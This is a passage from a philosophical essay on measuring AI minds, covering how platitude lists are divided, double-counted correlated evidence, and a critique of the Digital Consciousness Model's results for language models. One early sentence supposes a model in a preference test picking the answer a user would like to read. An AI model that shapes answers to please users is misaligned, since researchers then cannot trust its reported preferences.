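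Measuring a model's preferences raises the same problem in reverse, because it requires assumptions about the model's beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues mention exploratory research that evaluates models for preferences, including work by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Suppose a researcher offers a model two tasks and it chooses to write a poem instead of sorting a list. This shows a preference for writing the poem only if the model understands both descriptions and expects to get the task it picks. If it takes the question to be hypothetical, it may be choosing the answer that a user would like to read. The researcher can give the model the chosen task each time and see whether its choices change when the consequences do, but this tests its beliefs about the consequences along with its preferences.

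Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, describes a view that doesn't require us to establish either attitude first. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. We therefore test a whole assignment of beliefs and desires at once. If two assignments predict a model's actions equally well, as with the bets above, its actions don't show which is correct.

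## Redundant platitudes and the division of the list

An examiner who gives separate marks for belief and desire based on one set of bets counts the same evidence twice. She can make a similar mistake before she observes anything, if two platitudes on her list overlap in content. Removing the overlap only partly solves the problem, because the result also depends on how finely she divides the remaining platitudes.

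### Kinds of redundancy

A platitude is redundant on a list if the other items together entail it. The simplest case is a duplicate. "People tend to believe what they perceive to be so" has the same content as P2, so each entails the other, and we can strike out either but not both.

If a list contains both a generalization and one of its instances, such as the earlier item about perceiving and believing that it is raining, the instance is the one to remove, because the generalization entails it but not vice versa.

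Sometimes several platitudes entail an item that none of them entails alone. Lewis's list includes classifications such as "toothache is a kind of pain". Suppose it also includes the platitude that every kind of pain tends to make people want it to stop. Together, the two entail that toothache tends to make people want it to stop. This would be redundant as a further item, but we would not discover that by comparing the items in pairs.

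The word "tends" can make an item look redundant when it is not. Consider the claim that someone who wants q, and believes both p and "if p then doing a brings q about", tends to do a. P3 and P4 do not guarantee this claim, although together they appear to. By P3, such a person tends to believe that doing a brings q about, and by P4, someone who has that belief and wants q tends to do a. But if "tends" means "does so more than half the time", and each step succeeds in 70 per cent of cases, independently of the other, then both steps succeed in only 49 per cent.

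Two platitudes may also overlap even though neither entails the other. "People tend to believe what they perceive and what they remember" and "People tend to believe what they perceive and what others tell them" both include P2. A system that does not believe what it perceives loses two marks for this one failure.

Overlap is harder to define in general. A shared consequence is not enough, because any two statements A and B both entail "A or B". By that test, P1, about things in view, would overlap with P5, about unmet needs. The definition needs a narrower notion of content, on which "P1 or P5" is not part of the content of P1.

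### One theory, several lists

The cluster clause requires a system to satisfy most of the platitudes. Because "most" is a proportion of the sentences on the list, two lists with the same content can lead to different verdicts if they are divided into sentences differently. The division would not matter if the clause required all the platitudes, since a conjunction has the same content however many sentences we split it into.

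For example, we can divide P2 by the senses. Seeing that p tends to cause believing that p, and so do hearing, touching, smelling and tasting that p. If P2 covers every perception, and these are all the senses there are, the five new platitudes together are equivalent to P2. The list now has ten items, so a majority is six. If the recorder and the homing device have sensors for all five senses but are otherwise unchanged, the recorder satisfies seven items (P1, P3 and the five new ones), and the homing device satisfies only P1, P4 and P6.

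We could divide P4 by kinds of goal instead: reaching a place, finding an object, following something that moves, keeping away from something, and staying put. Suppose these kinds cover all goals and the operator can set any of them. The homing device now scores 7 of 10 and the recorder 3 of 10.

| How we write the list | Needed for a majority | Recorder | Homing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original six platitudes | 4 of 6 | 3 | 3 |
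| P2 in two versions, for sight and for the other senses | 4 of 7 | 4 | 3 |
| P2 in five versions | 6 of 10 | 7 | 3 |
| P4 in five versions | 6 of 10 | 3 | 7 |
| P2 and P4 in five versions each | 8 of 14 | 7 | 7 |

The recorder passes as soon as P2 comes in two versions. In general, suppose a system satisfies s of n platitudes, and we divide one that it satisfies into m parts, all of which it also satisfies. Its score becomes s + m − 1 out of n + m − 1, which is a majority if

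m > n − 2s + 1

For the recorder, n is 6 and s is 3, so m need only be greater than 1. A system that satisfies just one of the six platitudes would pass if we divided that one into six parts, since it would then score 6 of 11. Dividing a platitude that a system wholly fails lowers its score in the same way. If we can divide the platitudes freely, any system that satisfies some and fails others will therefore pass on one list and fail on another, and only systems that satisfy all or none will get the same result on every list.

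Writing P2 out five times in the same words would also give the recorder 7 of 10. Four of those items would be redundant, but none of the five versions for different senses is. Someone could believe her eyes and distrust her ears, so the platitude about hearing does not follow from the other nine items. Removing every redundant item from a list therefore does not settle how to divide it.

The two lists also differ more than they seem to if a system must have the states a platitude describes in order to satisfy it. With only its original camera, the recorder would score 3 of 10 on the list divided by senses, because it never hears, touches, smells or tastes anything. A person born deaf would also lose a mark, although her deafness doesn't make her less of a believer.

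### Counting every consequence

We might try to avoid the problem by counting everything that the theory entails, whether or not anyone has written it down. Karl Popper took a similar approach to truthlikeness, a theory's closeness to the truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains, the claim that the solar system has nine planets is false, but it is much closer to the truth than the claim that it has nine billion. Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false consequences without having fewer true ones.

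In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that on this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another. One reason is that a false theory cannot gain true consequences without also gaining false ones. If a theory already has a false consequence f and we add a truth t, it also gains the false consequence "t and f".

Counting consequences fails for the platitudes too. A system may satisfy or fail each of the six, which gives 64 possible patterns. If we treat the platitudes as simple sentences and count equivalent statements only once, the theory has 2⁶³ consequences built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Any system that fails at least one platitude satisfies exactly half of these, because we can sort the consequences into pairs that differ only in whether they allow that system's pattern, and the system satisfies one member of each pair. A stone and a person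 who fails only P6 would therefore get the same score.

Many philosophers have blamed Popper's difficulty on double counting. Suppose it is hot and rainy, and a forecast implies that it is hot and dry. Popper counts "it is hot" as a success and "it is dry" as an error, but he also counts "if it is not hot, then it is dry" as a second success, although that is true only because it is hot. We therefore have to choose which consequences to count, and that choice again raises the question of how to write the list.

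### Miller's weather forecasts

Miller also argued that the number of errors in a theory depends on the vocabulary we use to state it. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy, and three forecasters wrongly say that it is not hot. Forecaster A adds that it is rainy and windy, B that it is dry and windy, and C that it is dry and still. In this vocabulary, A makes one error, B makes two and C makes three.

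We can call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The weather in forecast A is rainy and windy but not hot, so it is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan.

| | Hot, rainy, windy | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
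| Forecast A | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Forecast B | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| Forecast C | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

Changing the vocabulary has turned the best forecast into the worst, although each forecast describes the same weather in both vocabularies. The two vocabularies are logically symmetrical, so we can't dismiss "Minnesotan" as a complicated word built out of simpler ones. Someone who grew up with "hot" and "Minnesotan" could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

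The same method can be applied to the platitudes without changing their number. We can keep P1 to P4 but replace P5 with "P4 holds if and only if P5 does" and P6 with "P4 holds if and only if P6 does". The new list as a whole is equivalent to the old one. The recorder that needs power fails P4, P5 and P6, so both new items are true of it, and it scores 5 of 6. The homing device still scores 3. If we instead replace P3 in the original list with "P2 holds if and only if P3 does" and P5 with "P2 holds if and only if P5 does", the homing device scores 5, because it fails P2, P3 and P5, and the recorder scores 3.

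### Looking for a privileged list

We could accept all this and still hold that some lists are better than others. Biologists who classified organisms by counting shared characteristics needed a rule about which ones to count. In their textbook *Numerical Taxonomy* (1973), Peter Sneath and Robert Sokal excluded characteristics that follow logically from others. For example, having four legs and being a quadruped should count once. They kept characteristics that usually occur together but are not logically connected, as may happen when both come from a shared mechanism. Their rule would remove the duplicate of P2 and the items about rain and toothache, but it would keep the five versions of P2, because none of those follows from the rest.

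Philosophers of science have proposed stricter rules for dividing a theory, for a different reason. Gemes (1993) points out that, on some accounts of evidence, the claim that the Earth has an elliptical orbit confirms the theory that all the planets have elliptical orbits and are made of green cheese. We want to say that the claim supports only the part about orbits, which requires a principled way to divide the theory into parts. Gemes calls such a division a natural axiomatization.

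Gemes, in *Content & Watkins' Account of Natural Axiomatizations*, discusses conditions that John Watkins suggested for such a division. One is that no axiom may follow from the others, which is the taxonomists' rule again. Another is that no word may occur inessentially. This rules out splitting P2 into one version for sight and one for the other senses, because we could replace those qualifiers with "on Tuesdays" and "on other days" and the pair would still be equivalent to P2. A third condition forbids an axiom with a component that already follows from the theory. It excludes "P4 if and only if P5", since P5 follows from the theory. It also stops us from joining P4, P5 and P6 with "and" into one long platitude about desire, which would have given the recorder 3 of 4.

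These conditions do well on the six-platitude theory, but a realistic list would include platitudes that need the names of the senses, such as that people can't see in the dark. "See" would then occur essentially in the list, so the condition on inessential words would no longer forbid dividing P2 by the senses. The ban on components also depends on which sentences we take as simple. To someone who had a single word for "P4 if and only if P5", P5 would be the compound. (Gemes also uses a notion of content narrower than logical consequence, which leaves "P1 or P5" out of the content of P1. With this notion we can say that two platitudes overlap if some part of their content is the same.)

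Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem*, represent a theory as a conjunction of its relevant parts, which are roughly its smallest informative consequences: simple sentences, their negations, and statements that join such sentences with "or". If P1 to P6 are the simple sentences, the version of the list that uses "if and only if" has the same smallest parts as the original, namely the six platitudes. Both systems then score 3 of 6 again.

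But the platitudes are generalizations, and each covers infinitely many instances. If the smallest parts of P2 are its instances, such as the one about rain, we have no finite number of parts to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related objection that the numerical version of the approach assumes finitely many relevant consequences, because it sums weights over them. Treating each general sentence as one part avoids this problem, but then P2 counts once or five times depending on whether we write it as one sentence or five.

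A stricter version counts only simple sentences and their negations. It would ignore a platitude such as "Frightened people tend to run or hide", which implies neither that they tend to run nor that they tend to hide. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (Cevolani and Festa 2020) avoids this kind of loss by allowing a theory to have partial consequences. According to the encyclopedia, this account is almost identical to one that measures how similar the possible situations are to the actual one. Miller's argument was originally about such measures, so we would still have to say which similarities count.

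### Natural divisions

The most direct reply to Miller is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" stand for real features of the weather, whereas "Minnesotan" groups hot rainy days with cold dry ones. Critics answer that we can't estimate how close a forecast is to the truth if we don't know which features are real. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If rain is one of the features that count, we have a reason to prefer forecast A to forecast B. In the vocabulary with "Minnesotan", rain by itself counts neither for nor against a forecast. A defender can reply that we have evidence about which features are real, such as whether they have causes and effects.

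This reply works better for the platitudes than for the weather, because Lewis asks for platitudes about causal relations. "P4 holds if and only if P5 does" means only that two causal claims are both true or both false. It doesn't describe one state causing another, so we have a reason to leave it off the list, and that reason doesn't depend on which words we happened to learn first.

Naturalness less clearly favours P2 over its five versions. Sight and hearing use different organs and parts of the brain, and everyone knows they are different senses. Thirst and hunger also depend on partly different mechanisms, which is a reason to divide P4 by kinds of goal. But these divisions may suit animals better than machines. In the recorder, one circuit might handle the signals from all five sensors. If we divided the list by how each system works, we would need different lists for a person and a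 recorder, and could no longer compare their scores.

Tichý answered Miller more radically, by denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. The actual weather and the weather in forecast A differ in only one respect in the first vocabulary, which makes them neighbours, but in all three respects in the second. If a possibility's identity depends partly on its neighbours, the apparent translations must be wrong somewhere. On this view, the six-item and ten-item lists might count as different theories, so their different verdicts would be unsurprising. But we would still have to decide which theory defines "belief". The encyclopedia raises a similar worry about the weather, that two groups of forecasters with the same evidence could make corresponding forecasts, and one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

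Perhaps we don't need a single privileged list. Papineau notes that counting theoretical assumptions is notoriously difficult, and thinks it wrong to set the threshold at exactly half. He would require a "large enough" set of them and leave that phrase vague. The vagueness is harmless if the same single candidate passes whether we set the requirement low or high. Similarly, how we divide the list doesn't matter for a typical adult, who passes on every division, or for a stone, which passes on none. It does matter for the recorder and the homing device, and without a reason to prefer one list, it is indeterminate whether they pass.

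### Reasons to keep some redundancy

Lewis adopted the cluster clause so that mental terms would still refer even if a few platitudes were false. Lengthening the list with duplicates does not help with this, because a duplicate is false whenever the original is.

Narrower versions do give some. Suppose psychologists discovered that people usually disbelieve what they smell. If P2 covers every sense, it would be false, and an otherwise ordinary person would score 5 of 6. On the list that replaces P2 with five versions, one for each sense, she would score 9 of 10. The longer list does better here because it separates the part of P2 that is still true from the exception. We could also keep P2 and add the five versions below it, so that some of them would remain true if P2 failed. But most of the added items would be redundant as long as P2 was true, and P2 would count for more than the other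 platitudes.

A list can also have more platitudes than it needs to identify the occupants of the roles, even though none of them follows from the rest. The detective in Lewis's story gives far more detail than his listeners need to identify the three conspirators, so they could still do so if he were wrong about when Y went up to the attic. Similarly, we might identify human belief both by how perception produces it and by how it guides action. If we were wrong about one, the other might still be enough. This is a good reason for a long and varied list, but not for repeating an item in other words.

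Repetition might also be evidence of which platitudes matter most to speakers. English has "seeing is believing", "I'll believe it when I see it" and "I saw it with my own eyes", which suggests that people treat the link between perception and belief as central. If so, the cluster clause is wrong to give every platitude equal weight. Papineau suggests ranking assumptions by how much they contribute to the definition, with those higher up adding more to the score. We could then list P2 once with a high weight, instead of accidentally giving it more weight by listing three sayings.

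But the number of sayings is a poor guide to an assumption's importance. People talk most about what is in doubt or makes a good story, and they often leave the most basic assumptions unstated. Few people remark that someone who is thirsty and knows where the tap is will probably go to it. Papineau's own test measures importance more directly, by asking speakers whether there would still be beliefs if an assumption turned out to be false.

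### Folk psychology as tacit knowledge

All these proposals assume that folk psychology is a list of sentences. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis, despite his talk of platitudes in 1972, is better understood as treating folk psychology as a set of principles that people follow when they interpret one another. Our grasp of these principles is more like our tacit understanding of grammar. The principles may be subtle, and stating them may take technical language that most people would struggle with. Lewis wrote in a letter that it would be enough if someone could recognise them, once explained, "as being something he believed all along".

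On this view, we can learn little about folk psychology from the number of platitudes. One linguist may write a single rule for regular English plurals, while another writes three, for the endings we hear in "cats", "dogs" and "horses", though both describe the same knowledge. If we marked a learner by the proportion of rules she followed, her mark would depend partly on which linguist had written the grammar.

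Elliott quotes a 1983 passage in which Lewis describes four causal links. Round things before the eyes cause a visual experience of something round. The experience changes the person's beliefs. Beliefs and desires that favour raising a hand cause an intention to raise it, and the intention causes the hand to go up. The first two links correspond roughly to P1 and P2. The other two divide P4 into two stages. Nothing in the passage corresponds directly to P3, P5 or P6.

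These links show that an ordinary description can favour one system without anyone intending it, though Lewis did not offer them as a list for scoring. The recorder has only half of them, the first two. If we count the homing device's motor commands as intentions, it has three of the four, lacking only the link from perception to belief. It would pass on this list and the recorder would fail, although they scored the same on the original six.

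Elliott describes Lewis as requiring that our states make folk psychology true, or near enough to true. This avoids counting sentences, but we still need to know how near a system comes to making it true. Elliott says that Lewis expected folk psychology to imply little that is definite about unusual cases, which would include the recorder. A more precise measure would have to settle whether failing to act on beliefs takes a system further from the theory than failing to learn from perception. Redescribing both systems without sentences would not settle that, because Miller's argument applies to distances between possibilities as well as to lists.

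## Correlated indicators and double-counted evidence

Even if no two platitudes on a list overlap in content, two of them can still be correlated because a system satisfies both through one mechanism. The homing device's goal register, for example, both drives its motors (P4) and points its sensors (P6). Whether the device should get two marks for this, or something closer to one, depends on what the marks are for.

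### Parts and symptoms

On a constitutive reading, a score measures how far a system realizes the roles. Acting on a desire and looking out for what one desires are both part of the role of desire. The device does both, so it gets both marks, however many registers it uses. On an evidential reading, the score is evidence about some further fact, such as whether the device is conscious. Someone who has watched the motors follow the register learns little more from watching the sensors follow it, so P6 should count for less after P4.

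Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox drew a similar distinction for social scientists in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement* (1991). Some measures are effects of the quantity being measured. For example, a depressed person sleeps badly and cries easily because she is depressed. Other measures make up the quantity or bring it about. Losing a job, getting divorced and moving house all add to the upheaval in a person's year, but the upheaval doesn't cause these events.

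The conventional wisdom was that the items on a good scale should correlate with one another. This makes sense for symptoms of depression, which have a common cause, but not for upheavals, since people who lose their jobs need not be more likely to move house. Dropping one symptom from a list of ten makes our measure of depression a little less precise, whereas if we drop divorce from a list of upheavals, we no longer measure quite the same thing.

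If we read the score constitutively, the platitudes are like the upheavals, and a high correlation between P4 and P6 is no reason to remove P6. Without P6, a device with its sensors bolted in place would lose no points for failing to look out for what it was seeking. If we read the score evidentially, we could drop P6 with little loss, as long as most devices that satisfied P4 also satisfied P6.

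Later critics objected to the idea that measures can constitute what they measure. Jeffrey Edwards argued in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (2011) that a measure is a recorded score, such as a tick on a questionnaire, and so cannot be part of anybody's life. The tick that records a divorce is an effect of the divorce, and may be a mistake, whereas the divorce itself is part of the upheaval.

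This seems right to me, and it means that even a constitutive score depends on evidence. Satisfying P4 is part of playing the role of desire, but an examiner's tick beside P4 is only evidence that the device satisfies it. The examiner in the earlier example gives the recorder ticks for P1, P2 and P3 after a single correct answer. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the answer was a fluke and the recorder satisfies none of the three, and otherwise it satisfies them all, her best estimate of the number satisfied is 2.7. That is the same as if she had run three separate tests that were each 90 per cent reliable. But the chance that all three ticks are wrong is 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for separate tests. On the constitutive reading, a shared source of evidence doesn't change the expected score, but it makes a large error more likely. This matters most where a verdict depends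 on passing a threshold, as it does under the cluster clause.

### How much a second indicator adds

On the evidential reading, we can calculate what a second indicator is worth. Let H be the hypothesis, for example that a system is conscious, and let E₁ be the discovery that it has a certain indicator. The likelihood ratio of E₁ is the probability of finding the indicator if H is true, divided by the probability of finding it if H is false:

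LR(E₁) = P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H)

Multiplying the odds on H by this ratio gives the new odds. For two indicators, the joint ratio is

LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not-H)

The last fraction compares how likely the second indicator is if H is true with how likely it is if H is false, given that the first indicator is present. If the indicators are independent both among systems for which H is true and among those for which it is false, this fraction equals the second indicator's likelihood ratio on its own.

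Suppose H has a prior probability of 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. Each indicator is present in 75 per cent of the systems for which H is true and 25 per cent of the others, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. The table shows how the probability of H changes when we find the first indicator, and then a second whose relation to the first varies.

| Second indicator | Chance of it, given the first: with H, without H | Joint ratio | Probability of H |
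|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 | 0.375 |
| A copy of the first | 100%, 100% | 3 | 0.375 |
| Partly dependent on the first | 90%, 60% | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| Independent of the first | 75%, 25% | 9 | 0.64 |
| Seldom found with the first unless H is true | 75%, 10% | 22.5 | 0.82 |

Someone who counts a copy as independent evidence gets a probability of 0.64 instead of the correct 0.375. Double counting exaggerates evidence against H in the same way. With these figures, the absence of an indicator has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Counting one absence once lowers the probability from 0.17 to about 0.06, and counting it twice lowers it to about 0.02.

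In the last row of the table, treating the indicators as independent would give the pair too little weight. This could happen if cheap robots had room for either a good memory or good sensors but rarely both, while conscious robots usually had both. So dependence doesn't always justify discounting the evidence. We should discount it when finding the first indicator raises the chance of the second by a larger factor if H is false than if H is true.

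### The effective number of items

A simple formula shows how quickly correlated items lose their value. If n scores have the same variance σ² and every pair has the correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent scores has the variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of items. Ten items correlated at 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Adding ten more would raise m only to 1.9, and however many were added, it could not exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

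The effect on a probability can be large. If we treated ten indicators with a ratio of 3 as independent, their joint ratio would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which would take a prior of 1/6 to more than 0.9999. Using 1.8 in place of 10 gives a joint ratio of about 7 and a probability of about 0.6. (This is only a rough guide, because the formula concerns averages of scores, and these indicators are simply present or absent.)

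The r in the formula must be the correlation that remains when we compare only systems for which H is true, or only systems for which it is false. Across all systems, good indicators of the same thing correlate because they indicate the same thing. Suppose that H is true of one system in six. Systems for which H is true usually have both of the independent indicators in the table, and the others usually have neither, so the two indicators have a correlation of about 0.16 across all the systems. We can still multiply their ratios without double counting.

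Nobody can sort systems into conscious and non-conscious groups to measure how strongly the indicators of consciousness are correlated. We can look for shared mechanisms and shared sources of error, but how much to discount correlated indicators remains a judgement. On the constitutive reading, no discount applies, because ten platitudes with a correlation of 0.5 still count as ten.

### How people's attributions cluster

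Some of the correlation between items comes from the people who score them. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner surveyed more than 2,000 people online to study how people attribute 18 mental capacities to 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot, God and a dead woman. A respondent considered one capacity, such as feeling pain, and judged which character in each of the 78 pairs was more capable of it.

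Gray, Gray and Wegner averaged the answers and looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to another. They found two dimensions. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, desire and consciousness. Agency accounted for 8 per cent and covered seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought. People rated God high on agency and low on experience. The capacities that the recorder comes closest to having therefore fall on a different dimension from desire, which suggests that people can conceive of something having those capacities without desire.

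If all 18 capacities were equally correlated, a dimension that accounted for 88 per cent of the variation would imply a correlation of about 0.87, and the effective number of items would be only 1.1. This is the wrong correlation for measuring double counting, because the characters ranged from a dead woman to a healthy adult, and any two capacities that healthy adults have and dead people lack will correlate strongly across such a group.

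In *Rethinking People's Conceptions of Mental Life* (2017), Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman asked people to rate particular beings, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities, and examined which ratings varied together from one respondent to another. In four studies they found three clusters, which they called body (including hunger and pain), heart (including emotions such as pride) and mind (including remembering and perceiving). They concluded that experience and agency may describe how people think beings differ from one another, but not how they divide up mental life. A scorer therefore can't look up a single correlation between two capacities, because it depends on which beings we compare and whose judgements we use.

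A rater's general impression of an AI system may influence her answers to many questions about it. Kang and colleagues (2025), cited in Hughes and Nguyen's *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims* (2026), found that people were more inclined to see consciousness in a language model's responses when those responses expressed emotion or reflected on the model's own thinking. People's prior views also affected their judgments. If such a response leads a rater to tick "has preferences", "has emotions" and "has a model of itself", the three ticks share a source of error even if the capacities are unrelated. Assigning the items to different raters would help with errors peculiar to one person, but less with an impression that the same fluent text makes on everyone.

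### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, had to deal with dependence among 206 indicators. Their model, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, assesses the evidence that a system has subjective experience, not whether it realizes the folk roles. Some of the indicators, such as consistent preferences, resemble what the platitudes describe, but they count only as evidence of consciousness. A system could therefore get a low result even if it realized all the roles, or a high one even if it failed several.

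The model's bottom layer consists of indicators, such as being made of carbon or solving certain visual puzzles, which provide evidence for 70 subfeatures, such as being able to shift focus as a task requires. The subfeatures, along with some indicators directly, provide evidence for 20 broader features, such as attention or intelligence. The features provide evidence for consciousness, and how much they provide depends on which of 13 stances one takes. Some stances are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, on which a central store makes selected information available to many specialised processes. Others are looser, such as the view that things are likely to be conscious if dealing with them feels like dealing with a person. Shiller and colleagues calculate the probability of consciousness under each stance and then average the 13 results, giving more weight to the stances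 that a small group of experts found more plausible.

Two ratings determine the strength of each link below the stances, such as the link between a subfeature and an indicator that is evidence for it. *Support* is how many times more common the indicator is in systems with the subfeature than in systems without it. *Demandingness* is higher the rarer the indicator is in systems without the subfeature. A fixed procedure converts verbal ratings into numbers. For example, an indicator with strong support and strong demandingness is present in about three in four systems with the subfeature and one in nine without it, so the likelihood ratio is 6.7 when the indicator is present and about 0.3 when it is absent. The model also allows for uncertainty about these figures. The links from features to consciousness work in the same way, except that their ratings differ between stances.

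Shiller and colleagues assume that once we know whether a system has a subfeature, the indicators of that subfeature are independent of one another. They make the same assumption at the other layers. They call this assumption unrealistic, because many indicators reflect capabilities with a common cause, and warn that it risks double counting. They illustrate this with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same agency report would be stronger evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker than two independent reports.

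The assumption also misrepresents some theories at the level of features. A theory may hold that two features matter only in combination, but in the model each contributes separately.

### What shared subfeatures prevent

Shiller and colleagues think the structure of the model partly protects it from double counting, because related indicators must pass through the same subfeature to affect the probability of consciousness. Suppose, in a simplified model in which a single subfeature bears directly on consciousness, that 75 per cent of conscious systems and 25 per cent of others have the subfeature. Learning for certain that a system had it would multiply the odds on consciousness by 3, and no number of indicators of the subfeature could multiply them by more than that.

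Suppose each indicator is present in three quarters of the systems with the subfeature and a ninth of those without it. The table compares this arrangement with one that links the same indicators directly to consciousness and treats them as independent. The prior is again 1/6.

| Indicators found | Joint ratio through the subfeature | Probability | Joint ratio if linked directly | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
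| 1 | 2.2 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 4.8 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.375 | over 2,400 | 0.998 |

The subfeature makes a great difference when there are many indicators, but it doesn't prevent double counting among the indicators below it. If the two indicators are copies of each other, the second should not change the result, yet it raises it from 0.30 to 0.36. The error can't grow much further, because the result can't exceed 0.375.

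The remedy fails when indicators with a common cause belong to different subfeatures. Fluency in language might help a chatbot to seem intelligent, describe itself coherently and express consistent preferences. If these count toward three subfeatures, each under a different feature, no single subfeature limits their combined effect. The remedy therefore depends on whether the designers grouped the indicators by cause. A grouping that suits animals, in which these abilities may have developed separately, could work poorly for a network that acquired all of them from the same text.

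The published result for humans suggests that the limits in the model have a large effect, keeping it from multiplying 206 ratios until the answer is certain. The evidence multiplies the odds on human consciousness by about 28, which is close to what three independent indicators with a ratio of 3 would do. This comparison is rough because the figure comes from an average over the stances.

### The opposite error

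The model also draws each indicator independently, which may give correlated indicators too little weight. Experts estimated the probability that a system had each indicator. In each of hundreds of runs, the model uses these probabilities to decide at random which indicators are present, and it then averages the results. If the experts give indicator A a probability of 0.8 and indicator B a probability of 0.9, A is present in about 80 per cent of the runs and B in about 90 per cent, but the presence of A in a run doesn't make B any more or less likely.

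Experts may be unsure about indicators A and B for the same reason, in which case the system probably has both or neither. Drawing each indicator independently then produces too many mixed cases and too few in which nearly all the indicators are present or nearly all are absent. Those cases would produce the highest and lowest probabilities of consciousness, so Shiller and colleagues regard this as a risk of undercounting.

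The two errors can partly offset each other, so correcting only one can make the estimate worse. Take two indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 when present and 1/3 when absent, that are really one indicator under two names. The experts think it 50 per cent likely that the system has it. If we draw the two separately and multiply their ratios, as a model with both assumptions would, the average probability from a prior of 1/6 is 0.25. If we correct only the draws, so that both are always present or both absent, the average rises to 0.33. If we also stop counting the indicator twice, it falls to 0.22, which is the right answer.

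### The results and how far to trust them

Shiller and colleagues applied the model to humans, chickens, 2024 language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts. They gave every system the same prior probability of 1/6 so differences in the results would reflect only the indicators.

| System | Range across the 13 stances | Weighted result | Likelihood ratio |
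|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.85 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 0.20 to 0.82 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | no higher than 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

(The ratio for ELIZA corresponds to a result of 0.01. A result of 0.006 would imply a ratio of about 0.03.)

The evidence raised the probability of consciousness in language models on four stances and lowered it on the other nine. The resulting probability was highest on the stance that emphasises complex thinking and lowest on stances that emphasise biology or electromagnetic fields. Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8 per cent chance of being conscious, since the figure depends heavily on the prior. They put more trust in the direction of the change and in comparisons between systems, which mostly stayed the same when they tried other priors.

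Double counting could affect the direction too, at least where the evidence is mixed. Suppose a chatbot has four indicators that all come from its fluency and lacks two that are unrelated. If each counts separately, with a ratio of 3 for presence and 1/3 for absence, the joint ratio is 81 × 1/9 = 9, which favours consciousness. If fluency counts only once, the ratio is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, which counts against it. But language models also lack a group of indicators, such as being made of carbon and using neurotransmitters, all because they are not organisms. Counting these absences separately would exaggerate the evidence against consciousness. We can't tell from the published ratio of 0.43 which group has the larger effect. For humans and for ELIZA, the direction is the same on every stance, and I expect no reasonable correction to reverse it.

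The problem of how to divide a list also arises with the choice of stances. The model includes two versions of recurrent processing theory, which connects consciousness with feedback loops, so when Shiller and colleagues weighted every stance equally, that theory got 2/13 of the total weight and global workspace theory got 1/13. The choice of weights made little difference in this case, since the result for language models was 0.08 with both equal weights and the experts' weights.

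The quality of the data also limits the results. Sixteen experts answered questions about language models, but ten completed only part of the survey. Two experts answered for chickens, and Shiller and colleagues supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA. They accept that an expert's views about machine consciousness may influence answers to questions such as whether a chatbot has preferences. This would create correlations like those produced by a rater's general impression, and subfeatures could not remove them because the same expert answers questions under every subfeature.

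The choice of prior in the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM) is also hard to separate from double counting. In a reply below *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, a summary by Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026), Shiller explains that the team settled on a prior of 1/6 early. He adds that one could work backwards to a prior from the strength of the evidence and a view about how a system with all the indicators should score. The team didn't do this, but would probably have reconsidered the prior if the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA had been very implausible.

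Suppose we think a system with every indicator should get a probability of 0.95, and the model gives its evidence a joint likelihood ratio of 100. The prior must then be about 0.16. If the ratio should have been 10 but double counting inflated it, the prior should have been about 0.66. So plausible results for familiar cases don't show that a model has avoided double counting, because a low prior can offset an inflated ratio. The low prior can then distort the results for unfamiliar cases, where it has more influence.

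These results cover models from 2024 and exclude later reasoning models and agents. An August 2026 article in *The Economist* used the same model and indicators, but with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. Differences between its results and those in the table could therefore reflect the new calibration as well as changes in the systems.

### Modelling the dependence between levels

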